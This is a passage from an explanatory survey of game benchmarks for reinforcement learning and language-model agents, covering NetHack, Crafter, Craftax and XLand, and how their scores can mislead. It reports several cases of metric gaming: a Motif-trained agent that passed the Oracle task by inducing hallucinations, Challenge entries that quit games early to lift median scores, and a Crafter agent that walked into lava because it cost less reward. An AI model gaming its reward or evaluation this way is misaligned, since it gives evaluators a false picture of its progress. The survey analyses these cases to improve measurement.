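This exposed a fault in planners that imagine a future situation and then try to reach it. About 3% of the situations that Skipper imagined could never occur in the level, and about 5% could not be reached from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent holding the sword could not reach a situation where it no longer held it. Zhao trained a separate network to reject such targets. Skipper then pursued them less often and succeeded more often on test levels with other amounts of lava. Zhao could measure these errors directly because the grids are small enough for a program to work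 out which situations the agent can reach.

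## Scoring progress in a full game: NetHack

MiniHack's tasks use monsters and items from NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. The full game is harder to use as a test because wins are so rare that researchers need a measure of partial progress. They have mostly used the game's own score, which can rise even when the agent gets no closer to winning.

### The game

In NetHack, the player controls a hero who must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon with over 50 floors, carry it back up, cross five final floors and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. The game generates much of the dungeon anew each time. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero dies starts again at the top of a different dungeon. Experts can win in tens of thousands of turns, but an average win can take hundreds of thousands.

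Players also need to know a great deal. Medusa, for example, lives on an island deep in the dungeon. The water around it can rust armor, erase scrolls and hide a kraken that drowns the hero. Medusa's gaze kills instantly unless the hero wears a towel as a blindfold or reflects the gaze back at her with a mirror. Few people would work all this out alone, and many rely on guides by other players.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

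*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected NetHack to the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning without changing the rules. The agent receives the map as a 21×79 grid of symbols, along with the hero's health, hunger and other statistics, the inventory, and the latest message. It has 93 actions, including 16 for movement, and the rest are commands such as eating, kicking and praying. The simulator runs about as fast as the Atari environment.

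Researchers can also set the seed, which identifies a whole game instead of one floor. It fixes less than a Procgen seed does, because NetHack generates each floor when the hero first arrives, using the same stream of random numbers that the hero's earlier actions drew on. Two agents with the same seed can therefore find different second floors.

The environment includes seven tasks that are easier than winning, such as reaching the stairs, finding food, and locating a character called the Oracle. For the main baselines, Küttler and colleagues gave IMPALA agents memory and trained them for a billion environment steps, changing the seed after every game. The table shows the results for four types of hero.

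| Hero | Reached the stairs (%) | Reached the stairs with a pet (%) | Mean score in the score task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77 | 62 | 748 |
| Valkyrie | 75 | 63 | 573 |
| Wizard | 80 | 67 | 314 |
| Tourist | 50 | 26 | 11 |

The agents learned to kick open locked doors and search for hidden passages, even though a misplaced kick can injure or kill the hero. In the score task, the monk reached an average depth of 5.4 floors. Only one agent found the Oracle, by luck, in a single game.

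### Held-out seeds

Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report the average score over 1,000 games on unseen seeds, along with the number of seeds used in training. They put no limits on training, but during testing agents may not reload a saved game or manipulate the random number generator.

In a separate experiment, agents were trained on restricted sets of seeds and tested on 100 held-out ones. Agents trained on few seeds scored well on those seeds but poorly in testing, much as in Procgen. With 1,000 seeds or more, the gap was small. NetHack may need fewer seeds than CoinRun because each game is long and can unfold in many ways.

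The agents in the table had a new seed for every game, so overfitting to particular dungeons can't explain why they scored only in the hundreds. They played about equally badly in new and familiar dungeons.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2021 was open to both trained agents and hand-written programs. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports 483 registrations and 631 submissions over 144 days. The organizers varied the hero's role, race, alignment and gender from game to game, so an entry that could play only Valkyries would do badly. They ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games.

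No entry came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the ranking. Rule-based programs took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median of about 5,300 points, while humans average 6.98 million in games they win. AutoAscend scored much higher with strong heroes, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000.

AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the game, including floors it has left, monsters it has seen and the contents of the hero's bag. It then chooses among hand-written strategies, and more urgent ones can interrupt the rest. A hero exploring a floor switches to combat when a monster appears, and from combat to emergency healing when badly hurt. In a fight, the program scores 34 options:

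- moving, hitting, shooting or zapping a wand, each in eight directions
- writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens many monsters
- waiting

The agent takes the option with the highest score. Its rules for food also helped considerably, especially with heroes who are weak in combat. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses until full, saves packed food for when there are none, and prays for help only when fainting from hunger.

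RAPH, the winner of the neural track, combined hand-written rules with a neural network. The rules decided when to eat, explore, manage the inventory or fight, and the network controlled only the fighting. The team trained the network on the parts of the game where a hostile monster was in view, while hand-written code played the rest. The network therefore didn't have to learn from rewards alone that the character needs to eat.

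KakaoBrain had the best purely neural entry. It split each command into parts, such as the type of action, the item and the direction, because a single key can mean different things at different moments. The team trained separate policies for five difficult roles and one for all the others. Each policy trained for 10 billion environment steps on a system that processed 100,000 frames per second with 224 processor cores and 16 GPUs.

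### Three times or four?

Hambro and colleagues write that the best rule-based program had nearly three times the median score of the best neural one. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) gives a figure of over four times.

The first figure compares AutoAscend with RAPH, because RAPH won the neural track, and implies a median of about 1,800 for RAPH. A lead of more than four times implies a median below about 1,300, so the second figure must refer to a weaker entry. Piterbarg and colleagues studied fully neural policies, so they were most likely comparing AutoAscend with the best fully neural entry, KakaoBrain's. If so, the two figures are compatible, and the larger one is the better estimate of how far pure reinforcement learning was behind. Neither figure isolates the effect of the learning method, since AutoAscend's programmers also supplied knowledge that other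 players had built up over years.

### High scores without progress

Ranking entries by median score affected how programs played. If an entry's median was 5,000 and one of its heroes had reached 6,000, going on to 60,000 would not change the median but would use up time, and the program had to complete thousands of games in about a day. Some entries therefore ended a game once the score passed a chosen threshold. 46% of RAPH's games and 34% of AutoAscend's ended in quitting, though Hambro and colleagues report clear signs of deliberate early stopping only for RAPH and the second-placed rule-based program.

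Other entries kept heroes on the top floors, away from dangerous monsters. This raises the median by protecting weak heroes, but a hero has to go deeper to win. Staying near the top also leaves heroes short of food, which probably helps explain why so many starved.

The score is a poor guide to progress even without such tactics. It depends on depth, kills, gold and items identified, among other things. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. Some of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than that and still lost. In Küttler and colleagues' experiments, monks rewarded for exploring reached floor 5.5 on average, about as deep as monks rewarded for score, but scored less because they avoided fights. Ranking agents by wins before score doesn't solve the problem if none of them wins.

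Scoring can also go wrong on narrower tasks. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained with Motif, a method that rewards an agent for events a language model rates as progress. The agent succeeded at the Oracle task 40% of the time, far above earlier results. It had learned to make the hero hallucinate, which in NetHack makes creatures look like other creatures. The only condition for success was that the Oracle's symbol appear next to the hero, so any creature that happened to take that form would pass.

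Hambro and colleagues suggest that future competitions reward specific achievements on the way to a win. That kind of scoring would also give wrong results if the Oracle's true identity were hidden, unless the check used the game's internal state instead of what the hero sees.

### Learning from recorded games

Since reinforcement learning alone did so badly, researchers tried teaching networks from examples. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), also led by Hambro, released recordings of 1.5 million human games from a public server and 100,000 games by AutoAscend. The human recordings show the screen but not the keys players pressed, so a network must infer the actions before it can imitate the players.

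Piterbarg and colleagues modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, and trained networks to imitate both the strategies and the actions. They also tried larger networks and added reinforcement learning. Their best network's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural ones when trained only on recordings, and 25% higher when also trained by playing the game. However, they found that increasing scale alone would not close the gap to AutoAscend.

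The teacher was a rule-based program with a median score of only about 5,300, so even a perfect imitator would have been very far from winning.

### Generalization, knowledge and planning

A low NetHack score can have at least three causes. The agent may have memorized its training games, not know how the game works, or know but fail to act on that knowledge over thousands of turns. Held-out seeds test only for memorization, and baseline agents trained on enough seeds largely passed that test. AutoAscend learned nothing from training levels, so its lead over the neural entries came from its programmers' knowledge and its long-running strategies.

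Procedural generation still matters even when an agent has read every NetHack guide. Guides can't give the route to the stairs in a dungeon that hasn't been generated yet, so they give general advice about rules and creatures. Testing on new seeds therefore stops an agent from following a memorized route while still letting it use memorized rules.

Holding out roles would be a harder test of generalization than holding out seeds. The Challenge rotated roles, but teams could practise with all of them, and KakaoBrain built separate policies for the hard ones. A researcher could train on every role except the Wizard and then test on Wizards, who depend on spells much more than most characters. Küttler and colleagues suggest testing transfer to unseen characters, but their baselines trained and played with the same character.

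### Language models on BALROG

Language models know much of what the guides contain, so their results are more informative about how well they plan and carry out a plan. BALROG, a benchmark that tests them on six games, converts NetHack's screen into text. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, it measures progress by the deepest floor reached, from 1 to 50, and the hero's highest experience level, from 1 to 30, instead of by the game's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that BALROG uses records of human games to convert each of these into a probability of eventually winning. The agent's progress is the higher of the two probabilities.

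A result of 2% therefore means that about 2% of the human players who reached that floor or experience level went on to win, not that the agent got through 2% of the dungeon. The measure ignores gold and minor kills, but it can overrate an agent that rushes downstairs. People who reach floor 10 usually have a character strong enough to survive there, while an agent may arrive with a weak one and die in the next fight.

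Early scores on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page were very low. Each model played five games, and OpenAI's o1-preview led with an average of 1.57%, followed by GPT-4o with 0.37%. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the standard error equaled the average, which with five games happens only when a single game scores above zero. The differences among these three models therefore mean almost nothing. Newer models have scored much higher.

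Some of the early difficulty may have come from the controls. The instructions for a language-model agent in *PRO-LONG* (2026) state that NetHack reads one key at a time, so engraving "Elbereth" takes 11 actions.

### Learning between games

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models get better at NetHack with experience. A model played ten games, studied them, and revised its own notes, strategies and Python tools. It then played ten new games with the revised material, and repeated this for 40 rounds. The model's weights never changed, and its only memory of earlier games was what it had written down. The table shows approximate mean scores for the first 30 games and the last 50.

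| Model | First 30 games | Last 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 showed a statistically reliable improvement. Every round used unseen games, so it must have learned something that applied to new dungeons. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse, although it had improved more per dollar than any other model in Singh and colleagues' combined results for chess, Go and Hex. How well a model learns from experience evidently also depends on the game.

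Claude Opus 5.5's final average is close to AutoAscend's median of 5,300, but the two are not directly comparable because a few very good games can raise an average without affecting a median. The score's other weaknesses also apply, so tripling it does not mean the model came three times closer to winning.

### Has an AI system won?

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns on a public server. To Kenny's knowledge, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The model wrote all the software that connected it to the game, including helper programs for tedious jobs and files that served as its memory. It came close on its first attempt and won on its third.

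The model could consult references during the run, including NetHack's source code. The win is therefore weak evidence that an agent can discover the game's secrets, but strong evidence that it can follow a plan for tens of thousands of turns in a dungeon it has never seen. Kenny had watched earlier models explain the game's dangers well and then fail to act on those explanations.

Two bots had already won earlier versions of the game. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot* article, the first win was by a program based on BotHack, on January 25, 2015. The second bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. It needed very little skill at NetHack because it could work out in advance which actions would be lucky. Its makers' page, *SWAGGINZZZ*, gives a total time of 7 minutes and 15 seconds, including the first six minutes, when a human played to find a fountain.

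Küttler and colleagues would consider NetHack solved only when an agent wins ten games in a row, without retries, on unseen seeds and with randomly chosen heroes. Astra's single win in three attempts falls far short of that standard, and it came with a Valkyrie, one of the easier heroes.

The software-testing company Antithesis has the most consistent record of finding wins. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the company's search software finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. But the software searches many possible versions of the same game, much as the Brute did in Atari, so a fatal mistake ends only one branch of the search. An agent playing under Küttler and colleagues' rules gets one attempt at each dungeon and can't go back.

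## Scoring by achievements: Crafter and Craftax

Crafter, the Minecraft-like survival game, already rewarded agents in the way the organizers of the NetHack Challenge later proposed. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and researchers report how often an agent unlocks each one. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game to run on GPUs, making it about 250 times faster, and called this version Craftax-Classic. Their paper, *Craftax*, also introduced a much larger game of the same name that borrows ideas from NetHack.

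### Staying alive and climbing the technology tree

A Crafter agent sees a patch of the map nine cells wide and seven high, along with its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest fall over time, and the agent restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes, and sleeping where monsters can't reach it. If any of the three hits zero, the agent starts to lose health, and the episode ends when its health runs out. Zombies roam the grassland, especially at night. Skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and lava kills the agent at once. An episode lasts at most 10,000 steps.

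Some achievements, such as drinking water or picking up a sapling, need no preparation. Others depend on a long chain of earlier ones. To collect a diamond, the agent has to:

1. Collect wood and place a table.
2. Make a wood pickaxe at the table, then use it to mine stone and coal.
3. Make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron.
4. Build a furnace out of stone.
5. Make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron, with both the table and the furnace nearby.
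6. Find a diamond and mine it.

Eating a plant has fewer prerequisites but requires a long wait. After planting a sapling, the agent may have to keep both itself and the plant alive for hundreds of steps before the fruit is ready.

The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. An agent's return is therefore roughly the number of achievements it unlocked, with a maximum of about 22.

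### Every training episode is also a test

Hafner limited training to one million environment steps. An achievement's success rate is the percentage of all training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. Crafter has no separate test set. Each episode takes place in a new world, so the agent can't have memorized the map, and its training performance already shows how well it copes with unseen levels. If episodes average 200 steps, an agent visits about 5,000 worlds.

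This means researchers don't have to split seeds into training and test sets, but they also can't measure a generalization gap, because there are no familiar worlds to compare the new ones with. The success rates also include the early episodes, before the agent had learned much. Suppose an agent never collects stone in its first 2,500 episodes and always does in the next 2,500. Its success rate is 50%, although it finished training at 100%. The rate therefore depends on how fast the agent learned as well as how good it became.

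### How the score works

Hafner combines the success rates into one number:

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

Here N is the number of achievements and s_i is the success rate for achievement i, as a percentage from 0 to 100. The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero.

In a game with only two achievements, an agent with a success rate of 90% on the common one and 0% on the rare one would score √(91 × 1) − 1, or about 8.5.

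| Common achievement | Rare achievement | Ordinary average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 8.5% |
| 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 12.5% |

Raising the success rate on the common achievement by five percentage points barely changes the score, while a one-point gain on the rare achievement raises it by almost half. An ordinary average would rise more from the five-point gain. Hafner wanted the score to favor rare achievements because an agent that finds a diamond in 1% of episodes has discovered something new, unlike one that collects wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90%.

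The formula heavily rewards small gains on rare achievements. Raising a success rate from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + s_i, as does raising it from 49% to 99%. Finding one diamond per hundred episodes, perhaps by luck, therefore counts as much as making an unreliable skill nearly perfect.

### Why return and score can disagree

The original 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the two measures can rank agents differently. The three learning agents are PPO, Rainbow and DreamerV2, which learns to predict what will happen in the game and trains its policy on the predictions.

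| Player | Score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Rainbow beat PPO on return and lost to it on score. The success rates for individual achievements explain why:

| Achievement | Rainbow (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat a zombie | 39.6 | 2.0 |
| Eat a cow | 26.1 | 12.0 |
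| Make a wood pickaxe | 4.8 | 21.1 |
| Collect stone | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Place stone | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Rainbow's lead on zombies adds 0.38 points of return per episode, while PPO's leads on the two stone achievements add less than 0.05 together. In the score, those two small leads offset more than four fifths of the zombie lead. Rainbow had become good at fighting near the start of the game, and PPO had gone slightly further up the technology tree. Hafner also averaged the return, but not the score, over only the last 100,000 steps of training. Neither the difference in return nor the difference in score is large compared with the variation between training runs, so this comparison is better evidence about how the two measures differ than about how the algorithms do.

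Success rates for individual achievements need a random baseline, as Procgen returns do. Random actions unlock "wake up" in 94% of episodes and "collect sapling" in 50%, so a high rate on either is weak evidence of skill.

The human figures come from five people who received instructions and practised for several hours before Hafner recorded 100 of their games. They unlocked all 22 achievements in only 5% of games, ate a ripe plant in 8% and collected a diamond in 12%.

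### Beating humans on reward but not on score

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report the first agent to exceed the human return within a million steps. It earned 67.4% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic, compared with 65.0% for human experts on the original Crafter. However, its score was 27.9%, well below the humans' 50.5%.

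The reward percentage and the score are on different scales. The reward percentage is the return divided by 22, which is close to the ordinary average of the success rates. The score is a geometric mean and can never be higher than that average. Comparing the agent's 67.4% reward with the humans' 50.5% score therefore doesn't show that the agent was far ahead. Some papers, such as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), report both score and return, which helps readers avoid this mistake.

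The agent's score is low partly because it rarely unlocked the hard achievements. But its score also covers all of training, including the poor early episodes, while the humans' hours of practice don't count toward theirs. An agent that matched the humans by the end of training would still score below their 50.5%, so the score exaggerates the humans' lead.

Like DreamerV2, the agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the previous ones and the agent's action. PPO trains the policy on real play and, after the first 200,000 steps, on predicted play as well. The reward fell from 67.4% to 33.5% when Dedieu and colleagues used predictions from the start, before the model was accurate, and to 55.0% when they trained only on predictions.

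Another important part of the method relies on the game's graphics. Each image is a 9×9 grid of tiles, each 7×7 pixels, and the program cuts the image into these tiles before passing it to the model. The reward was 57.3% with pieces of 5×5 pixels and 45.6% with pieces of 9×9 pixels. The agent handles new worlds well, but some of its success comes from knowledge of Crafter that the agent's designers supplied.

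The conference version by Dedieu and colleagues gives a reward of 69.7%, probably from a slower variant of the same method. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, have since reached 72.5% reward and a 35.6% score. They started from Dedieu and colleagues' faster variant and added a step that can copy tiles from the previous image, so that cows and trees don't vanish or multiply in the predictions. Their own comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from a better way of encoding each tile's position in space and time, which raised the reward from 68.6% to 71.9%. The copying step added another 0.6 points.

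### Craftax: nine floors and a bigger budget

Matthews and colleagues found that limiting training to a million steps had made Crafter a test of sample efficiency. When trained for a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one GPU, PPO with memory averaged about 90% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic. It reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

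Craftax is designed to be harder than Crafter. It has nine generated floors connected by ladders, from a surface much like Crafter's world to a final boss. It has 19 kinds of creature instead of three, and adds spells, armor and bows. Some enemies require a particular approach. Fire elementals, for example, resist ordinary weapons, so the agent needs magic or an enchanted sword. Potions come in several colors, and the game reshuffles their effects in every episode, so an agent has to try them and remember the results. One of its developers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single game.

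Craftax has 65 achievements in four groups, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a total of 226 points. In early experiments every achievement was worth one point, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died soon after going down. The weights make the risk more worthwhile. They also make the percentage of maximum reward in Craftax a weighted average of success rates, whereas in Crafter it is nearly an ordinary average.

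Craftax has two official challenges. One limits the agent to a million steps and tests how efficiently it learns. The other allows a billion steps, so the agent has much more practice, and is meant to test exploration, planning and memory. At five steps per second, a person would need a little over two days to play a million steps and more than six years to play a billion. Both challenges give the agent a list of numbers describing what is in view instead of an image, because this runs about ten times faster.

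### Exploration bonuses that didn't help

Matthews and colleagues trained PPO for a billion steps with and without memory, and also tried three methods that add a reward for exploring:

- Random Network Distillation rewards observations that are unlike earlier ones.
- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards situations that the agent's own model predicts badly.
- E3B rewards the agent for moving away from what it has already seen in the current episode.

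None of the bonuses improved the return, and E3B lowered it significantly. Matthews and colleagues suggest that Craftax already gives rewards often enough for ordinary learning, so the bonuses may be a distraction. Memory helped, mostly with the second group of achievements. No agent made progress on the two hardest groups. Agents often entered the first dungeon but almost never the gnomish mines below it, and extending the training of PPO with memory to 10 billion steps barely changed this.

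The success rates for individual achievements showed changes in behavior that the return didn't. As training went on, agents defeated zombies in fewer episodes, and the best agent, PPO with memory, had the largest drop. Zombies live only on the surface, and the stronger agents were spending their time underground, where achievements are worth more. A success rate depends on what an agent tries to do as well as what it can do, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has forgotten a skill.

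The other surprise was that E3B had the lowest return but the highest success rate for eating a ripe plant, which PPO with memory ignored. The bonus apparently led the agent to try different things, though not the ones that earn the most points.

### A hundred billion steps

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) describes a PPO agent trained on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times as many as in the original Crafter benchmark. The table shows the agent's success rates in percent at different points in training. The last row is calculated from all 22 achievements.

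| Achievement | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0 | 21 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 35 | 74 | 97 | 94 |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 15 | 31 | 42 |
| Eat a ripe plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 53 |
| Average of all 22 | 23 | 55 | 79 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

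After the first billion steps, the agent's success with plants rises from 3% to 53%, but its average rises by only about 7 points, so a reader who saw only the average might think it had almost stopped learning. It still fails at the diamond more than half the time, but it does much better than the human experts on both achievements. The last column is imprecise because all of its original values are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from just 36 episodes. With that few, the figure for plants has a standard error of about 8 points. There was also only one training run.

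Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 new episodes of the agent after 10 billion training steps. In 69% of them, the agent died by walking into lava. Clumsiness alone doesn't explain these deaths, because in almost all of them the agent's food, water or rest was at 2 or less just before it died, and in 57% it still had full health. Starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for each health point lost, but stepping into lava doesn't reduce it at all.

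Recovering health also can't fully make up for losing it, because PPO gives later rewards less weight. Here, each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1%, so losing a health point now and regaining it 50 steps later has a net value of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99^50, or about −0.04. Once few achievements remain, dying quickly can maximize expected reward.

Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 points for dying. It stopped walking into lava, and its success rates for the diamond and the plant both rose significantly. So at least part of the first agent's difficulty with these achievements came from its reward. The agent also had no memory, so it couldn't remember where it had seen a lake or which caves it had already searched.

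### What each budget tests

The best results depend heavily on the game and the number of steps:

| Game | Steps | Agent | Maximum reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 1 million | Kim and colleagues' world model | 72.5 |
| Craftax-Classic | 1 billion | PPO with memory | About 90 |
| Craftax | 1 million | Kim and colleagues' world model | 7.1 |
| Craftax | 1 billion | PPO-trained transformer | 18 |

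The 7.1% may not be the record. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports a new best result on Craftax at a million steps, with gains of 10% to 45% over existing world models. A 10% gain over Simulus, the previous leader at 6.6%, would be a score of about 7.2%. The world models in the table learned from images instead of the official list of numbers, which probably made their task harder.

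The 18% comes from *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), which describes it as the best average so far, presumably at the billion-step budget. That is about 41 of the 226 points. *PACE* (2026) uses the same budget to compare ways of choosing training levels, and tests the agents on 20 held-out levels. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) trained an agent on the full game without its built-in rewards. The rewards came instead from about 90 skills that a language model wrote as short programs. On four difficult tests, the agent matched or beat agents trained on the true rewards.

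In Craftax-Classic, which method looks best depends largely on the training budget. Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent had an average success rate of 23% after a million steps and needed between 10 and 100 million to match what Kim and colleagues' world-model agent achieved in one million. But the world-model agent's million steps took 48 hours on one GPU, while a billion PPO steps took 51 minutes on a newer one. If the budget were an hour of computing instead of a million steps, PPO would win easily. A limit on steps makes sense when practice is expensive, as it is for a physical robot, but in a fast simulator it rewards methods for saving steps that take almost no time to run.

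In the full game, however, ten times as much training barely helped PPO. The billion-step challenge is therefore a better test of exploration and long-term planning than the million-step one, where agents mostly learn the basic achievements that Craftax shares with Crafter.

Scores under either budget don't separate an agent's ability to handle new worlds from its ability to play at all. An agent that never finds a diamond might also fail on a map it had seen a thousand times. A researcher could train an agent on 200 fixed worlds, as in Procgen, and compare its success rates on those worlds and on new ones. If the agent collected wood equally often in both but found diamonds only in the familiar worlds, it would probably have memorized where the diamonds were.

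## Generating rules and goals, and simulating them on GPUs

Every Crafter world has a new map, but the 22 achievements and the recipes for unlocking them stay the same. Procgen and NetHack also generate new levels of a fixed game. A generator can go further and vary the goal, or the rules for what happens when two objects meet. Researchers can then test an agent on unfamiliar games as well as unfamiliar maps.

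DeepMind did this on a large scale in 2021 with XLand, a private 3D environment. It trained agents for up to 200 billion steps, and few other groups had the compute to do the same. Later suites such as XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix use simpler worlds that run on GPUs, so a university lab can train agents for billions of steps.

### Worlds, goals and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the other players. To make a world, the generator picks the size of a rectangular area and fills it with matching tiles, such as ramps and floors at different heights. It then adds objects in three colors and four shapes, and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds. A 9×9 grid alone allows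 more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

A game gives each player a goal built from predicates, which are simple conditions that are either true or false at any moment. They describe whether one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another. A goal can negate conditions, join them with "and", and offer alternatives with "or". One example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent who is not holding a yellow sphere". The player's reward at each step is

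r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if condition j of alternative i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 1 whenever every condition of at least one alternative holds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the return is the number of steps, out of 900, during which the player met its goal.

This language can describe many familiar games. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay out of the opponent's sight. With about 200 conditions, and three alternatives of three conditions each, it can describe more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

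The agent sees a first-person image and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It doesn't see its reward either, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. The difficulty of a goal can depend heavily on the other players. For example, picking up a purple sphere is easy if the opponent stands still and hard if the opponent wants the same sphere.

### Filtering the training tasks

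Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. Before training on a task, the system therefore runs the agent and a policy that acts at random on it ten times each. It keeps the task only if the random policy does badly and the agent almost always beats that policy but rarely scores high.

The cutoffs for these tests also change during training. The system trains several agents at once with different cutoffs and occasionally replaces a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. As the agents improved, their training tasks came to include stronger opponents and more competitive games. In one comparison, removing the filter lowered performance by about 65%.

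In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind trained five generations of agents. After the first generation, each agent began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. Each agent in the last generation experienced 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second on eight TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. At that speed, 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

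### Scoring by percentiles

The test set pairs 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven sets of opponents, for 11,746 tasks in total. The training process rejected any proposed task that overlapped with the test set. Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator would produce very rarely or never.

As with Procgen's games, raw returns can't be compared across these tasks, so Stooke and colleagues divide each return by an estimate of the best return their trained agents can achieve in that game. They then report the 0th to 50th percentiles of the normalized scores. A 10th percentile of 80% means that the agent achieved at least 80% of the estimated best return on nine out of ten tasks.

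One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more. Suppose agent A scores 100% on six tasks out of ten and zero on the rest, while agent B scores 50% on all ten. A has the higher average, but B does better at the lower percentiles, so neither counts as better.

| Agent | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
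| Best of generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Best of generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

A median of 112% means that the agent beat the reference agents on a typical task, not that it beat people or played perfectly. The first column sets a low standard, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to meet it. The 10th percentile is the most informative figure, and it rose the most.

The final agent earned no reward on about 5% of the tasks. Nearly all of these required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which Stooke and colleagues consider impossible even for a person. One hand-made task suggests that the agent also lacked the skill to get an opponent to a particular floor. The opponent in this task follows the agent around, so the agent only has to lead it there. The agent failed to do this until it had practiced the task for 100 million steps.

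### Ramps and chasms

On the hand-made tasks, the final agent averaged 585 out of 900. Even a perfect player would average below 900 because it needs time to reach its goal, so the agent earned at least 65% of the best possible return. It could play hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training.

In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a ledge with no ramp, a situation the training generator never produces. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind says such behaviors often look accidental but occur consistently. The agent failed when it needed to build several ramps. It also failed when a chasm lay between it and the target, because it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable areas.

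Stooke and colleagues also trained the agent on selected hand-made tasks for another 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) each. Its average return rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-step maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes averaged 9%, and most never earned a reward.

### Working out hidden rules

The 2021 agent had one attempt at each task, in a world whose physics never changed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, adds production rules to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, a purple cube might replace them. Sometimes the agent can't see the rule and has to discover it by experiment.

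The agent, called AdA, gets several trials at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights don't change, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. The first trial is a zero-shot test, and the later ones measure how well the agent adapts.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. When given more trials, it did better on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. In one hand-made task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in the early trials, then repeated the successful one more and more efficiently.

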